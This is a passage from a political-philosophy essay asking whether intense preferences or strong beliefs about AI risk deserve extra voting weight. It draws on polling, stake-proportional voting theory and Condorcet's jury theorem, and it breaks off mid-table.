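The many people who fear for humanity don't all share the parent's prediction either. When Quinnipiac asked in September which danger concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears criminals or hostile governments might want tight control over who can use powerful systems but have no strong view on whether companies should keep building them.

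Some people have several of these worries at once. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main concern is job losses, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentions *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and says he doesn't know where AI will end up. He adds that he can do nothing to control it. If he also thinks no policy could control it, he may worry about AI without caring which policy wins.

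### Politics and identity

Since 2023, liberals have become more concerned that AI might end humanity, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide between parties. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

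Extinction would kill liberals and conservatives alike, so different stakes can't explain this gap. Liberals may have paid more attention to the warnings, or trusted the people who gave them. Many people also take their cue from politicians they support, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as ABC News notes. In the AP-NORC poll, though, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. People can agree that a disaster would be worth preventing even if they disagree about how likely it is.

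The psychologists David Boninger, Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent, in *Origins of Attitude Importance* (1995), traced the importance people attach to an attitude to self-interest, identification with a group and values. An earlier study by John Sivacek and William Crano (1982) shows the effect of self-interest especially clearly. Michigan was about to vote on raising the legal drinking age. Most of the students they questioned opposed the change whatever their age, but those young enough to lose the right to drink were much more willing to telephone voters about it.

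This account has a clear place for interest-driven and value-driven intensity, but not for belief-driven intensity. Self-interest in this research means what people think a policy will do to them, whether or not they are right. A psychologist using these categories would therefore class the parent as self-interested, like the illustrator, because the parent thinks his life and his children's lives are at stake. Group identification fits the YouGov figures better than it fits the parent or the illustrator. It can affect intensity by making people care about an issue because their side does, and by changing what they believe about the facts.

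### Extinction as a campaign message

By 2025, warnings of extinction had reached a very large audience but had not produced a mass movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, and what would work better. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to play down the warnings' appeal.

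A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI to find which would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it came only fourth of six.

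Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they may notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI hard to imagine, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test shows which messages people preferred but not which of these explanations is right. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely, as other surveys cited in the paper suggest. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very improbable has little reason to spend time trying to prevent it, even if thinking about death doesn't make them defensive.

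The method also has limits as a measure of intensity. People had to choose between messages, so one theme had to come last, but that theme can still move a few people a great deal. Nobody in the test had to sign or do anything. Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups, who cared deeply about their work, rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A large personal stake therefore doesn't automatically make someone care about policy.

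Warnings about extinction affect what people worry about. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses and other damage, though a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. It also takes much less to raise a person's concern in a survey than to get her to campaign.

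In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. AI was a low priority for them, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because pressure on those subjects can also lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners follow this advice, observers will no longer be able to tell their motives from their slogans. A parent worried about extinction might carry a placard about illustrators' jobs because he thinks it will persuade more people.

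### What moves the campaigners

National polls reveal little about campaigners, since a sample of one or two thousand people will include very few, if any, who have marched against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who belong to the AI safety community, describe its motives in a footnote: "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They think its members are unusual in being able to face such warnings and remain effective. This account fits belief-driven intensity, but it is a remark by insiders, not a finding. It also describes people who joined early. The marchers of late 2026, some of whom came to oppose data centres, may have different reasons.

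A survey could apply the counterfactual test by asking campaigners whether they would keep protesting if they accepted their opponents' estimate of the danger. PauseAI supporters who would stop are like the parent, while those who would keep protesting to protect their jobs are like the illustrator. A few might keep protesting because they find even a very small risk to future generations unacceptable.

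The Seismic research describes one group of likely activists, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, estimated at 20.2 million people. They are one of 20 segments into which the researchers sorted the public of the five countries, using answers to 15 questions about AI and society. They use AI eagerly and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They also protest more often than the average citizen and are acutely worried about AI's risks. They get more out of AI than most people do, so a dislike of the technology or a lack of benefit from it can't easily explain their worry.

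### Baptists, bootleggers and investors

Some critics doubt that the professed fear of catastrophe really drives the demand for regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983 for a common kind of alliance. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because people who wanted a drink on a Sunday had to buy from them.

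The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are mainly chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected their companies from start-ups and open-source competitors, but they also include people who receive salaries or grants for raising the alarm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar accusation against large technology companies that year. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

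The counterfactual test distinguishes the two kinds of ally by whether they would still want a licensing law if they came to think AI was safe. A Baptist would stop asking for the law, but a bootlegger would still want it because it would keep out his competitors. His intensity is interest-driven, though he presents it as a belief about danger. Licensing could well help large companies keep out competitors, since they can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over far more sales than a start-up can.

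It is harder to show that particular companies are doing this. OpenAI helped to defeat California's 2024 safety bill, which a bootlegger would be unlikely to do unless it wanted a different law. Fortune reports that by autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They might want everyone to slow down so that their companies keep their lead, or because they are frightened by what they are building.

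What people give up is better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) Reuters reported that another researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could become an existential threat. Two resignations don't show what most people in the industry think, but it would be hard to call either man a bootlegger. Andreessen's argument also does little to explain the views of the ordinary Americans who are very concerned about human survival, since almost none of them would profit from a licensing law.

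The same suspicion applies to optimists. Andreessen's firm has invested heavily in AI and helped fund one of the political committees set up to elect candidates who favour light regulation. In the Seismic survey, optimism about AI was concentrated among men and the better-off, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about its negative effects. This pattern fits the idea that interests shape beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that richer people trust existing institutions more and see AI as part of a system that works for them.

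Interests can also shape beliefs without dishonesty. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a real lawsuit over a road accident. They assigned one person in each pair to the plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's, and asked both to predict what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. The difference was much smaller when people read the file before learning which side they were on. Those who knew their side first had apparently read the evidence in its favour without meaning to.

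An engineer who joins an AI company before reading the arguments about risk is in much the same position as the plaintiffs who knew their side first. So is a campaigner who takes a job with a safety organisation before reading the replies to those arguments. Both may be reporting exactly what they believe, so their opponents would be wrong to call them liars, but could reasonably ask what they believed before they took the job.

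### Motive and truth

Even a proven motive would not show whether a belief about AI was true. A company might exaggerate the danger of floods to sell more flood insurance, but knowing this would not help us predict how high the river will rise.

A person's motives affect how much we should learn from what they say. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI is safe, and she knows that a certain shareholder would call it safe whether it was or not. When he does, she should stay at 70 per cent, since she would have heard the same thing either way. It would be a mistake to lower her estimate to 50 per cent because he has money in AI, since his shares are not evidence of danger. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who would warn of danger whatever the facts.

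If the shareholder gives an argument or publishes a test of a model, she has more information to judge by. His financial interest is a reason to check the work carefully, and perhaps to ask which results he left out. But if other people can repeat the test and get the same result, his motive for running it no longer matters much.

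## Why intensity might deserve weight, and what each argument assumes about stakes

The illustrator can ask her fellow citizens to give way because she would lose so much from continued development and most of them would gain so little. Political theorists have given four reasons for agreeing: giving way would do more good in total, be fair to people who otherwise keep losing, show them respect and leave them in control of their own lives, or keep the peace. These reasons depend on different facts about an intense minority, and some of those facts are true of the illustrator but not of the parent.

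### Total welfare

The utilitarian argument assumes that the better policy is the one that does people more good in total, and that the strength of a person's preference shows how much she would benefit from getting her way. If both are true, a government should add up the strength of preferences on each side instead of counting people, and Dahl's 49 passionate voters should defeat his 51 lukewarm ones.

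A long-standing objection to weighing intensity is that it can't be compared between people. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Taken strictly, this would stop us from saying that a family who lose their home to a motorway lose more than a driver gains by saving two minutes. Public bodies make comparisons like that all the time, using facts about money, health and housing. Comparing reports of feeling is much harder, because people may describe equally strong feelings with different words, such as "extremely" and "quite".

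The parent's case would raise a problem even if we could measure feelings exactly. The illustrator would gain 30 units from a pause. The parent would gain 30 only if he is right that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. If his neighbour is right that it would lower the risk by half a point, he would lose 5. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people thinks like either the parent or the neighbour. If 14 think like the parent, the town's feelings add up to 420 units for a pause and 430 against. If 15 do, they add up to 450 for and 425 against, so one convert reverses the policy without changing what a pause would do. However many people agree with the parent, a pause would benefit the town by 3,000 units if he is right and leave it 500 worse off if the neighbour is right.

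Many people also think that weighting votes by intensity would reward fanatics. Thomas Schwartz wrote in *The Logic of Collective Choice* (1986) that favouring people with intense preferences means favouring the bigoted, the greedy and the meddlesome. The illustrator is none of these, but a man who hates the idea of machine-made pictures might care as much as she does and lose nothing from them. If strong feelings earned extra votes, everyone would also have a reason to intensify their feelings or fake them. A utilitarian can avoid both problems by giving weight to what people stand to gain or lose, regardless of how strongly they feel.

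### Minorities who keep losing

Most voters can put up with losing because they expect to win on other occasions. Speakers of a minority language may not expect to win if the same majority defeats them on schools, broadcasting and road signs. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, a thesis on persistent minorities, starts from the premise that an ideal form of government should be justifiable even to them. If that is right, and they lose only because there are fewer of them, they seem to have a claim to win sometimes, ideally on the issues they care about most and the majority cares about least.

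Equal votes don't require majority rule, so they alone don't show that the losers have nothing to complain about. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a system that picks one ballot at random and lets it decide. Everyone has the same chance of influencing the result, and a group with 10 per cent of the votes would get its way about a tenth of the time. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality because it doesn't account for the power people have just by belonging to the larger group.

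A group can have a grievance even if it usually wins. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) imagines a pub whose customers vote on three questions about the following Friday: whether to show football or golf, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them desperately want the football, another third strongly object to an entrance fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the third who care most lose to the other two thirds, who slightly prefer the alternative. Everyone wins two votes out of three, but nobody comes on Friday because each customer lost the vote they cared about most.

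The parent has neither grievance. He may usually vote with the majority on taxes or schools, so he isn't a constant loser. He does lose on the question that matters most to him, but the people who vote against a pause will die too if he is right, unlike the customers who vote for smoking, who don't share the allergy. Their vote would be a terrible mistake, but they wouldn't gain anything at his expense. Taking turns wouldn't help him either. A language minority that wins a tenth of the draws gets about a tenth of what it wants, while the parent expects one lost draw to be enough to kill his children.

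### Respect and control over one's own life

The argument from equal respect assumes that shared institutions should give equal consideration to everyone's interests. If a decision affects some people far more than others, equal votes can fail to do this, because many people with small interests can outvote a few with large ones. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that respect requires unequal power in such cases. For example, if a whole country voted on where one village should put its bus stop, the villagers could reasonably feel slighted, even though every citizen had an equal vote.

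The argument from autonomy starts from the idea that people should run their own lives, so a person should decide matters that concern only her. When a decision concerns several people, each has more control over her own life if her say increases with how much the decision affects her. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate this with three voters and three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one voter and very little to the others. As in the pub example, each proposal loses two to one if votes count equally. If the person most affected by each proposal has more than half the voting weight on it, all three pass. Angell and Huseby also find it implausible that someone whose life a decision would ruin should have the same say as someone who would hardly notice it.

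Both arguments support the illustrator, because she would bear a loss that most people escape. They give the parent much less support. If he is right, his neighbour's life is at stake as well as his own, and equal respect gives no reason to count his life for more than hers. Autonomy may even count against him, since giving him extra power over AI policy would also give him extra power over her life. He could complain that the majority is gambling with his children's lives without his consent. But his neighbour is staking her own life on the same forecast, and she could make a similar complaint about a pause that delayed a treatment she needed.

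### The proportionality principle and its theorem

Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, combine these ideas in their proportionality principle, the view that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They think we already follow it in many cases. Towns decide local matters, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and nobody else gets to vote on what you believe, because only you have a stake in that. In national elections the stakes are roughly equal, so everyone has one vote.

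A stake in their sense is the difference a decision makes to a person's interests, which include everything that makes a life go well, not only money. In the typical cases, they write, "it does not suffice to feel strongly about an issue" to get more power. An illustrator who lost half her income would therefore keep her extra votes even if the loss didn't bother her, while a stranger who was deeply upset by it would get none. They also reject extra votes for technical expertise.

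They support the principle with a theorem about voting. Suppose that each person's number of votes equals her stake, and that everyone votes for the option that is better for her. The option with the most votes is then the one that does the most good in total. Berndt Rasmussen illustrates the rule with three friends who are deciding whether to eat in or go to a restaurant. Abby and Beth would slightly prefer to go out. Charlie is nearly broke and could not afford enough to eat there, so she has three times as much at stake. With invented figures for how well off each would be, the decision looks like this:

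| Person | Eating in | Eating out | Stake, and so votes | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abby | 6 | 7 | 1 | out |
| Beth | 5 | 6 | 1 | out |
| Charlie | 5 | 2 | 3 | in |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 5 | in, by 3 to 2 |

Eating in wins by one vote and is better by one unit. This would happen with any figures:

1. A person who is better off eating in casts as many votes for it as she gains by it, so the votes for eating in add up to the total gains from eating in.
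2. For the same reason, the votes for eating out add up to the total gains from eating out.
3. The difference between the two totals of well-being is the gains of those who do better eating in, minus the gains of those who do better eating out.
4. This is also the difference between the two totals of votes, so whichever option wins the vote has the higher total of well-being.

If all three friends had the same stake, each would have the same number of votes, and the rule would become ordinary majority voting.

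Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own version gives extra weight to people who are badly off. If I(x) is how well off a person is under option x, she gets |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))| votes in a choice between x and y, where f is a function that rises more and more slowly. If f is the square root, a person who would rise from 1 to 4 gets one vote, and so does a person who would rise from 100 to 121, although the second gains seven times as much. The four steps still work if we replace each figure in the table with its transformed value. The winner is then the option with the highest total of transformed values.

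Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be useful even if officials knew all the stakes, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option is better for them. For example, a council can see that a bypass would greatly change life on one street without knowing whether the residents would welcome the quiet or miss the passing trade.

Angell and Huseby object that the measure gives equal stakes to two equally well-off people even if a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. The formula doesn't do this, because a person whom the decision barely affects has almost the same figure under both options, so the difference is small. Their stronger objection is that somebody has to choose f, which means settling a disagreement about justice before anyone has voted.

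The theorem also assumes that people know what is good for them. If Charlie wrongly thought the restaurant was cheap, she would cast her three votes for going out, and the worse option would win by five votes to none. Extra votes make a mistake more damaging. Berndt Rasmussen shows that, under certain conditions, the rule still works almost perfectly in a large electorate whose members are only somewhat better than chance at judging the options. But the parent and his neighbour disagree about which of them is the better judge of AI risk.

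Ordinary elections sometimes come close to the same result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a 40 per cent minority with high stakes can win if more than a third of the lukewarm 60 per cent stay at home. But people decide whether to vote partly by how strongly they feel, so low turnout among the lukewarm would help the parent as much as the illustrator.

### Everyone's life or nobody's

Officials could give the parent and his neighbour votes in proportion to their stakes in AI policy without estimating how likely catastrophe is, which is what the voters disagree about. If AI is likely to cause a catastrophe that a pause would prevent, both their lives are at stake, and if it isn't, neither life is, so their stakes are equal either way.

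We can check this by treating the earlier figures as measures of the three people's interests. In the table, a plus sign means a person would be better off with a pause. The illustrator now has the same interest in survival as the others, as well as her 30 units of commissions.

| If the truth is that a pause would | Parent | Neighbour | Illustrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower the risk by 4 points | +30 | +30 | +60 |
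| lower the risk by half a point | −5 | −5 | +25 |
| definitely prevent a catastrophe | +990 | +990 | +1,020 |
| make no difference to catastrophe | −10 | −10 | +20 |

The parent and his neighbour have equal stakes in every row. Angell and Huseby leave open whether a person should have a say because a decision will actually affect her, or because it probably or possibly will, but the answer doesn't change how these two compare. The illustrator should have twice as many votes as either of them if the 4-point figure is right, and five times as many if the half-point figure is right. If a pause would definitely prevent a catastrophe, her commissions hardly matter, and all three should have almost the same number of votes.

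The parent might say that he has more at stake because he can see the danger. But a coach passenger who is sure that the bridge ahead will collapse is in no more danger than the other passengers, only more frightened. If they vote on whether to turn back, his fear doesn't entitle him to a second vote, though the others should ask him why he thinks the bridge is unsafe.

So if people get votes in proportion to their stakes, and catastrophe is the only thing at stake, everyone gets one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting according to conflicting beliefs, as long as all the beliefs are reasonably well informed. The parent can therefore vote according to his forecast and his neighbour according to hers. Having only one vote doesn't show that he is wrong about AI, and he will win if he persuades enough people.

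### Unequal stakes

Even in a catastrophe that killed everyone, some people would lose more than others. A 20-year-old may have 60 years of life ahead of her and an 80-year-old only eight. If a pause lowered the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, it would save the younger woman 2.4 expected years and the older one about a third of a year. Weighting votes by remaining years of life would give the younger woman seven and a half times as many votes.

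Illness could make just as much difference. Suppose a patient will die in two years unless AI helps to find a cure, which would give her another 30. If a pause cut her chance of a cure from 20 per cent to 10, she would lose three expected years, and she would regain at most a third of a year if the pause also lowered the risk of catastrophe by 4 points. Overall, she would have slightly more at stake than the 20-year-old, but her interest would be in avoiding the pause. If the pause lowered the risk by only half a point, she would have about ten times as much at stake as the 20-year-old. Stake-weighting could therefore hurt the campaign for a pause.

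The equal-stakes argument is therefore only roughly true of the whole population, but none of these differences depends on what a person believes. A young sceptic has as much life to lose as a young campaigner, and they would get the same number of votes. The relevant comparison for the parent is with people who are like him in every way except that they think AI is safe, and he has no more at stake than they do.

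The same reasoning applies to hopes. If an enthusiast is right that superintelligence would let people live for 1,000 years, almost everyone has a great deal to gain, and if he is wrong, nobody does. Either way, he would get no extra votes for his enthusiasm. The patient's hope is different because she would benefit from a cure that most people don't need. But to give her the right number of votes, officials would have to decide how likely AI is to find that cure, and so take sides in another disputed forecast.

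The investors with the most money at risk may not have the largest stake. Angell and Huseby accept that their version of proportionality would sometimes give a rich person more influence, but they deny that larger sums of money always mean stronger interests. A few poor people who would lose a place essential to their way of life might have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula also gives less weight to gains and losses for people who are already well off. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a book chapter on voluntary exchange, notes that a person with few resources has more at stake in any deal because she has less to fall back on. By that reasoning, an illustrator without savings could have a larger stake than a shareholder who loses many times as much money.

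The chapter also argues that equal votes are justified if people have roughly equal stakes in the political system as a whole, even when individual decisions affect them unequally, because they can put more effort into the issues that matter most to them. An old man may have less at stake than a student in AI policy but more in pensions. This reasoning works for most policies, but if AI policy could affect whether the student lives, it would be odd to tell her that her say over pensions makes up for having too little say over AI.

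If the parent is right, the larger inequality is between people who have a vote and people who don't. An AI catastrophe that began in California would kill people in Kenya, who cannot vote in American elections. Counting the votes of people from outside can easily change a result. Berndt Rasmussen gives the example of Stockholm, where about 53 per cent of voters in the city approved a congestion charge in 2006, while commuters from the surrounding area complained that they would have to pay it too. Fourteen nearby municipalities held their own votes, and Berndt Rasmussen combines all the ballots and finds about 52.5 per cent against the charge.

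Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the proportionality principle calls for some kind of world government, because so many decisions now have effects everywhere. Here it does matter who is right about AI. A vote on AI should include the whole world if catastrophe is a serious danger, but local votes may be enough if AI will only raise local electricity bills. The parent's belief, if true, is therefore a reason to give billions of other people a vote.

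### People who cannot vote

Future generations also have something at stake, but they cannot vote. Berndt Rasmussen notes that the theorem assumes everyone with a stake votes, so it cannot show that the winning option is best when some of them cannot vote. Animals, very young children and people in a coma are also in this position.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond with the more basic principle that everyone's interests should be represented in proportion to their stakes. Competent adults represent themselves, and anyone who can't should have a trustee, who uses that person's share of power as well as her own. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests.

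On major political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children equally over all voters, though this argument might seem to give the parent extra votes on behalf of his children. They accept that parents are often the best judges of what a child needs in the short term, but doubt that parents have any special insight into children's long-term political interests. They think the case for spreading representation equally is even stronger for future generations. The only people we could assume to have no genetic interest in the future are those who have no children and are too old to have any. Designing institutions as if these people had no moral interest in the future either would be insulting, and might make them care less about it.

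The longtermist could object that he is a better trustee than most. He thinks about future people all the time, while many voters never do, and under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own test the best trustee is whoever is most likely to get those people's interests right. But caring about future people doesn't ensure that his vote helps them. Voting for a pause would serve them well if it prevented extinction, but might only delay benefits to them if the danger is imaginary and AI would make the world richer and healthier. Before appointing him because he favours a pause, officials would have to decide that his forecast is correct.

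Sharing the trusteeship equally avoids this, but it may achieve very little. If each of 100 voters has one vote of her own and nine on behalf of future people, and casts all ten the same way, a result of 51 to 49 becomes 510 to 490. The extra votes matter only if people cast them differently from their own, for instance because a separate ballot makes them stop and think. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would harm the people who are never born as a result. If it would not, those people have no stake in preventing it, although people who will be born anyway still have a stake in the kind of world they inherit.

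### Keeping the peace

The argument from stability is that a society depends on people's willingness to cooperate even when they lose a vote. People who care enormously may stop cooperating if the majority overrules them, while people who hardly care will not much mind giving way, so it can be sensible to let the intense minority win. Unlike the other three arguments, this one has no premise about what people actually stand to lose.

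In Kendall and Carey's example, guests at a dinner party want to play bridge, but Mr Smith is tired. The guests have to consider both what would be right and what would keep them on good terms. If they insist on bridge, he will play grudgingly and spoil the evening. Kendall and Carey think that a political system that ignores such reactions is unstable and defeats its own purposes by losing cooperation it could have had. But they deny that intense preferences should get "the green light just because they are intense". They think a well-built system can let each side foresee accurately how the other will react.

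Even accurate foresight may not prevent a disaster. Kendall and Carey give the American system the highest marks for foresight in the years before the Civil War, when the southern senator John C. Calhoun warned plainly that the agitation over slavery would end in disunion. According to the political scientist Seth Hill, Dahl blamed the war on intense preferences about what should happen to the western lands.

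The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, quoted by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, described voting as an agreement to "try strength by counting heads instead of breaking heads". On his account, the minority gives way because it knows it is smaller. But a headcount is a good guide to who would win a fight only if both sides are equally willing to fight, and people who think their lives depend on the result may be far more willing than their opponents.

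This argument works better for the parent than the other three do, because it depends on what he will do, not on whether he is right. People usually accept defeat in an election because they can try again at the next one. The parent thinks there may not be many more elections, so he has less reason to wait. He might join a blockade or go to prison for the cause, which the illustrator probably would not do for her commissions. So far the protests have been too small to suggest that campaigners like him could make a country hard to govern. And if a pause angered people in the majority, such as patients, investors and industry workers, giving way to the parent could cause more trouble than it prevented.

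The argument from stability, however strong, is about prudence, not fairness. If a wedding guest threatens to make a scene unless he sits at the top table, his hosts may be wise to agree, but that doesn't mean he deserves the seat. Someone who shared the parent's beliefs but obeyed the law and only wrote polite letters would gain nothing from the argument, although her case would be the same. People with a baseless fear could gain a great deal if they were angry enough, as could a company that threatened to move its laboratories abroad. Governments known to give way to threats could also expect more of them.

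A government acting out of prudence may not even have reason to adopt the pause the parent wants. It could keep the illustrator on its side by paying her for her lost commissions, which would give her everything she stood to gain. No payment would do the same for the parent, because he would expect to die before he could spend it.

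## The argument that strong beliefs deserve no extra weight

The parent could accept that he has no more at stake than his neighbour and still ask for extra weight, on the ground that he holds his view far more strongly than she holds hers. Peter Jones takes up this kind of claim in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*. Jones grants that the intensity of a want should ideally influence a decision, but questions whether the intensity of a belief is relevant. A case for that doubt has four steps:

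1. The strength of a want matters because satisfying a stronger want does more for the person who has it.
2. A judgement aims at being correct.
3. Holding a judgement strongly does not make it more correct.
4. So strength gives a judgement no claim comparable to the one it gives a want.

If Mr Smith, the tired dinner guest in Kendall and Carey, wanted to stay in twice as much, a quiet evening would do him about twice as much good. But the road would be just as passable if Mr Jones became twice as sure that snow had closed it.

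The second step is weakest for moral judgements. Some philosophers think moral convictions are attitudes, which cannot be correct or incorrect. If so, the longtermist could ask the government to treat his concern for future generations as a strong want. But he would then have to say that future people should be protected because of how much good it would do him, and few people with strong moral convictions would describe them that way. The parent can't argue this way, because he and his neighbour disagree about what a pause would do.

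The third step leaves open the possibility that strength is a sign that a judgement is correct, even though it doesn't make the judgement correct, just as a cough can be a sign of flu without causing it. Only separate evidence could show whether strength is such a sign. The conclusion removes one reason for giving strong beliefs extra weight, but there may be others.

The parent and his neighbour have equally strong wants. He cares six times as much as she does about which policy wins only because he expects a pause to lower the risk by more than she does. If officials counted his preference six times as heavily as hers, they would be favouring his forecast over hers without looking at the evidence for either.

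### Preferences and verdicts

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit describe two answers to the old question of whether a vote should express a preference or a judgement. Under the preference ideal, a person votes for the outcome he would pick if he could choose alone, taking into account everything he cares about. Under the judgement ideal, he votes for what he thinks is best for all, giving no special weight to himself or people close to him. John Stuart Mill held the second view, writing that a vote has no more to do with the voter's personal wishes than "the verdict of a juryman".

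The utilitarian form of the preference ideal allows for intensity. If the point of voting is to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, a count that included their strength would be better than a headcount. Libertarians hold the same ideal for a different reason. Nobody can be allowed to choose the government alone, so they think the next best thing is to combine the choices that each person would make alone. This version offers less support for giving the illustrator's preference extra weight, since she and a lukewarm opponent would each make one choice.

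A juror who is passionately sure of the defendant's guilt gets one vote, like every other juror. She can put her passion into arguing with the others, and she has every reason to. Brennan and Pettit point out that two people who differ in judgement, unlike two who differ only in preference, must each believe that one of them is wrong. The judgement ideal requires only that people can be wrong about some political questions, not that every political question has an objective answer. People can clearly be wrong about how a pause would affect the risk of catastrophe.

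The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron draws a similar contrast between the view he associates with Jeremy Bentham, that a vote stands for the satisfaction the voter would get from winning, and the view he associates with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, that it stands for the voter's opinion about the common good. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), the philosopher David Estlund explains that Rousseau's voters give their opinion on a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the vote. Rousseau therefore thought that a citizen who sold his vote was "answering a different question from the one he was asked". In *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, Estlund defends the view that votes are statements about the common interest, but leaves open whether people have a duty to vote that way.

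The Marquis de Condorcet showed why giving everyone one vote can be a good way to combine judgements. If voters judge independently and are, on average, more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Three such voters, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, will reach the right answer by majority vote about 65 per cent of the time. If one of them gets three votes because she feels more strongly, she decides every question alone, and the group will be right only 60 per cent of the time unless strong feelings make her a better judge.

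Waldron warns that the theorem also works in reverse. If each of the three has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 35 per cent of the time, and they would do better to let one person decide. Condorcet thought that prejudice could make people worse than chance on many questions, and AI risk may be one of them. But if passion has nothing to do with accuracy, a person picked by lot would decide as well as the most passionate one.

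Waldron defends equal votes on grounds of respect as well as accuracy. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his claim that giving individual votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". By that reasoning, the neighbour could fairly complain if her vote counted for less than the parent's because she was calmer, even if the group's decisions were no worse. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also appeal to respect, but they favour unequal votes, with more for people who have more at stake. The parent has no more at stake than the neighbour.

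### When voters answer different questions

In real elections some people vote for what they want and others for what they think is best for everyone. In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed how badly this can turn out, in a case summarised in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives*. Option A is in the interests of 40 per cent of voters and option B in the interests of the other 60 per cent. Wolff equates the common good with the interest of the majority, so B serves the common good. Four-fifths of each group realise this, but the other fifth wrongly think that A does.

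Suppose the 40 per cent vote for their own interest and the 60 per cent vote for what they think is the common good. A gets all the votes of the first group and a fifth of the second, which adds another 12 per cent of the electorate. A wins by 52 to 48, although it is in the interests of only a minority and only 20 per cent of voters think it best for all.

Berndt Rasmussen replies that mistakes, rather than mixed motives, are to blame. The reply extends the theorem that when votes are in proportion to stakes, the better option wins if everyone knows her own interest and votes for it. Suppose one person then switches to voting for the common good. If she was already voting for the better option, nothing changes, and if she was not, she moves her votes to it and increases its lead. The same is true of each further person who switches, so mixed motives do no harm as long as nobody is mistaken.

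Berndt Rasmussen also reaches Wolff's result without any mixing. Suppose everyone votes out of self-interest, but a fifth of the 60 per cent wrongly think that A is better for them. A again wins by 52 to 48. Berndt Rasmussen concludes that mixed motives have nothing to do with the problem, which goes too far, as we can see by varying Wolff's example:

| How people vote | Nobody mistaken about the common good | A fifth mistaken |
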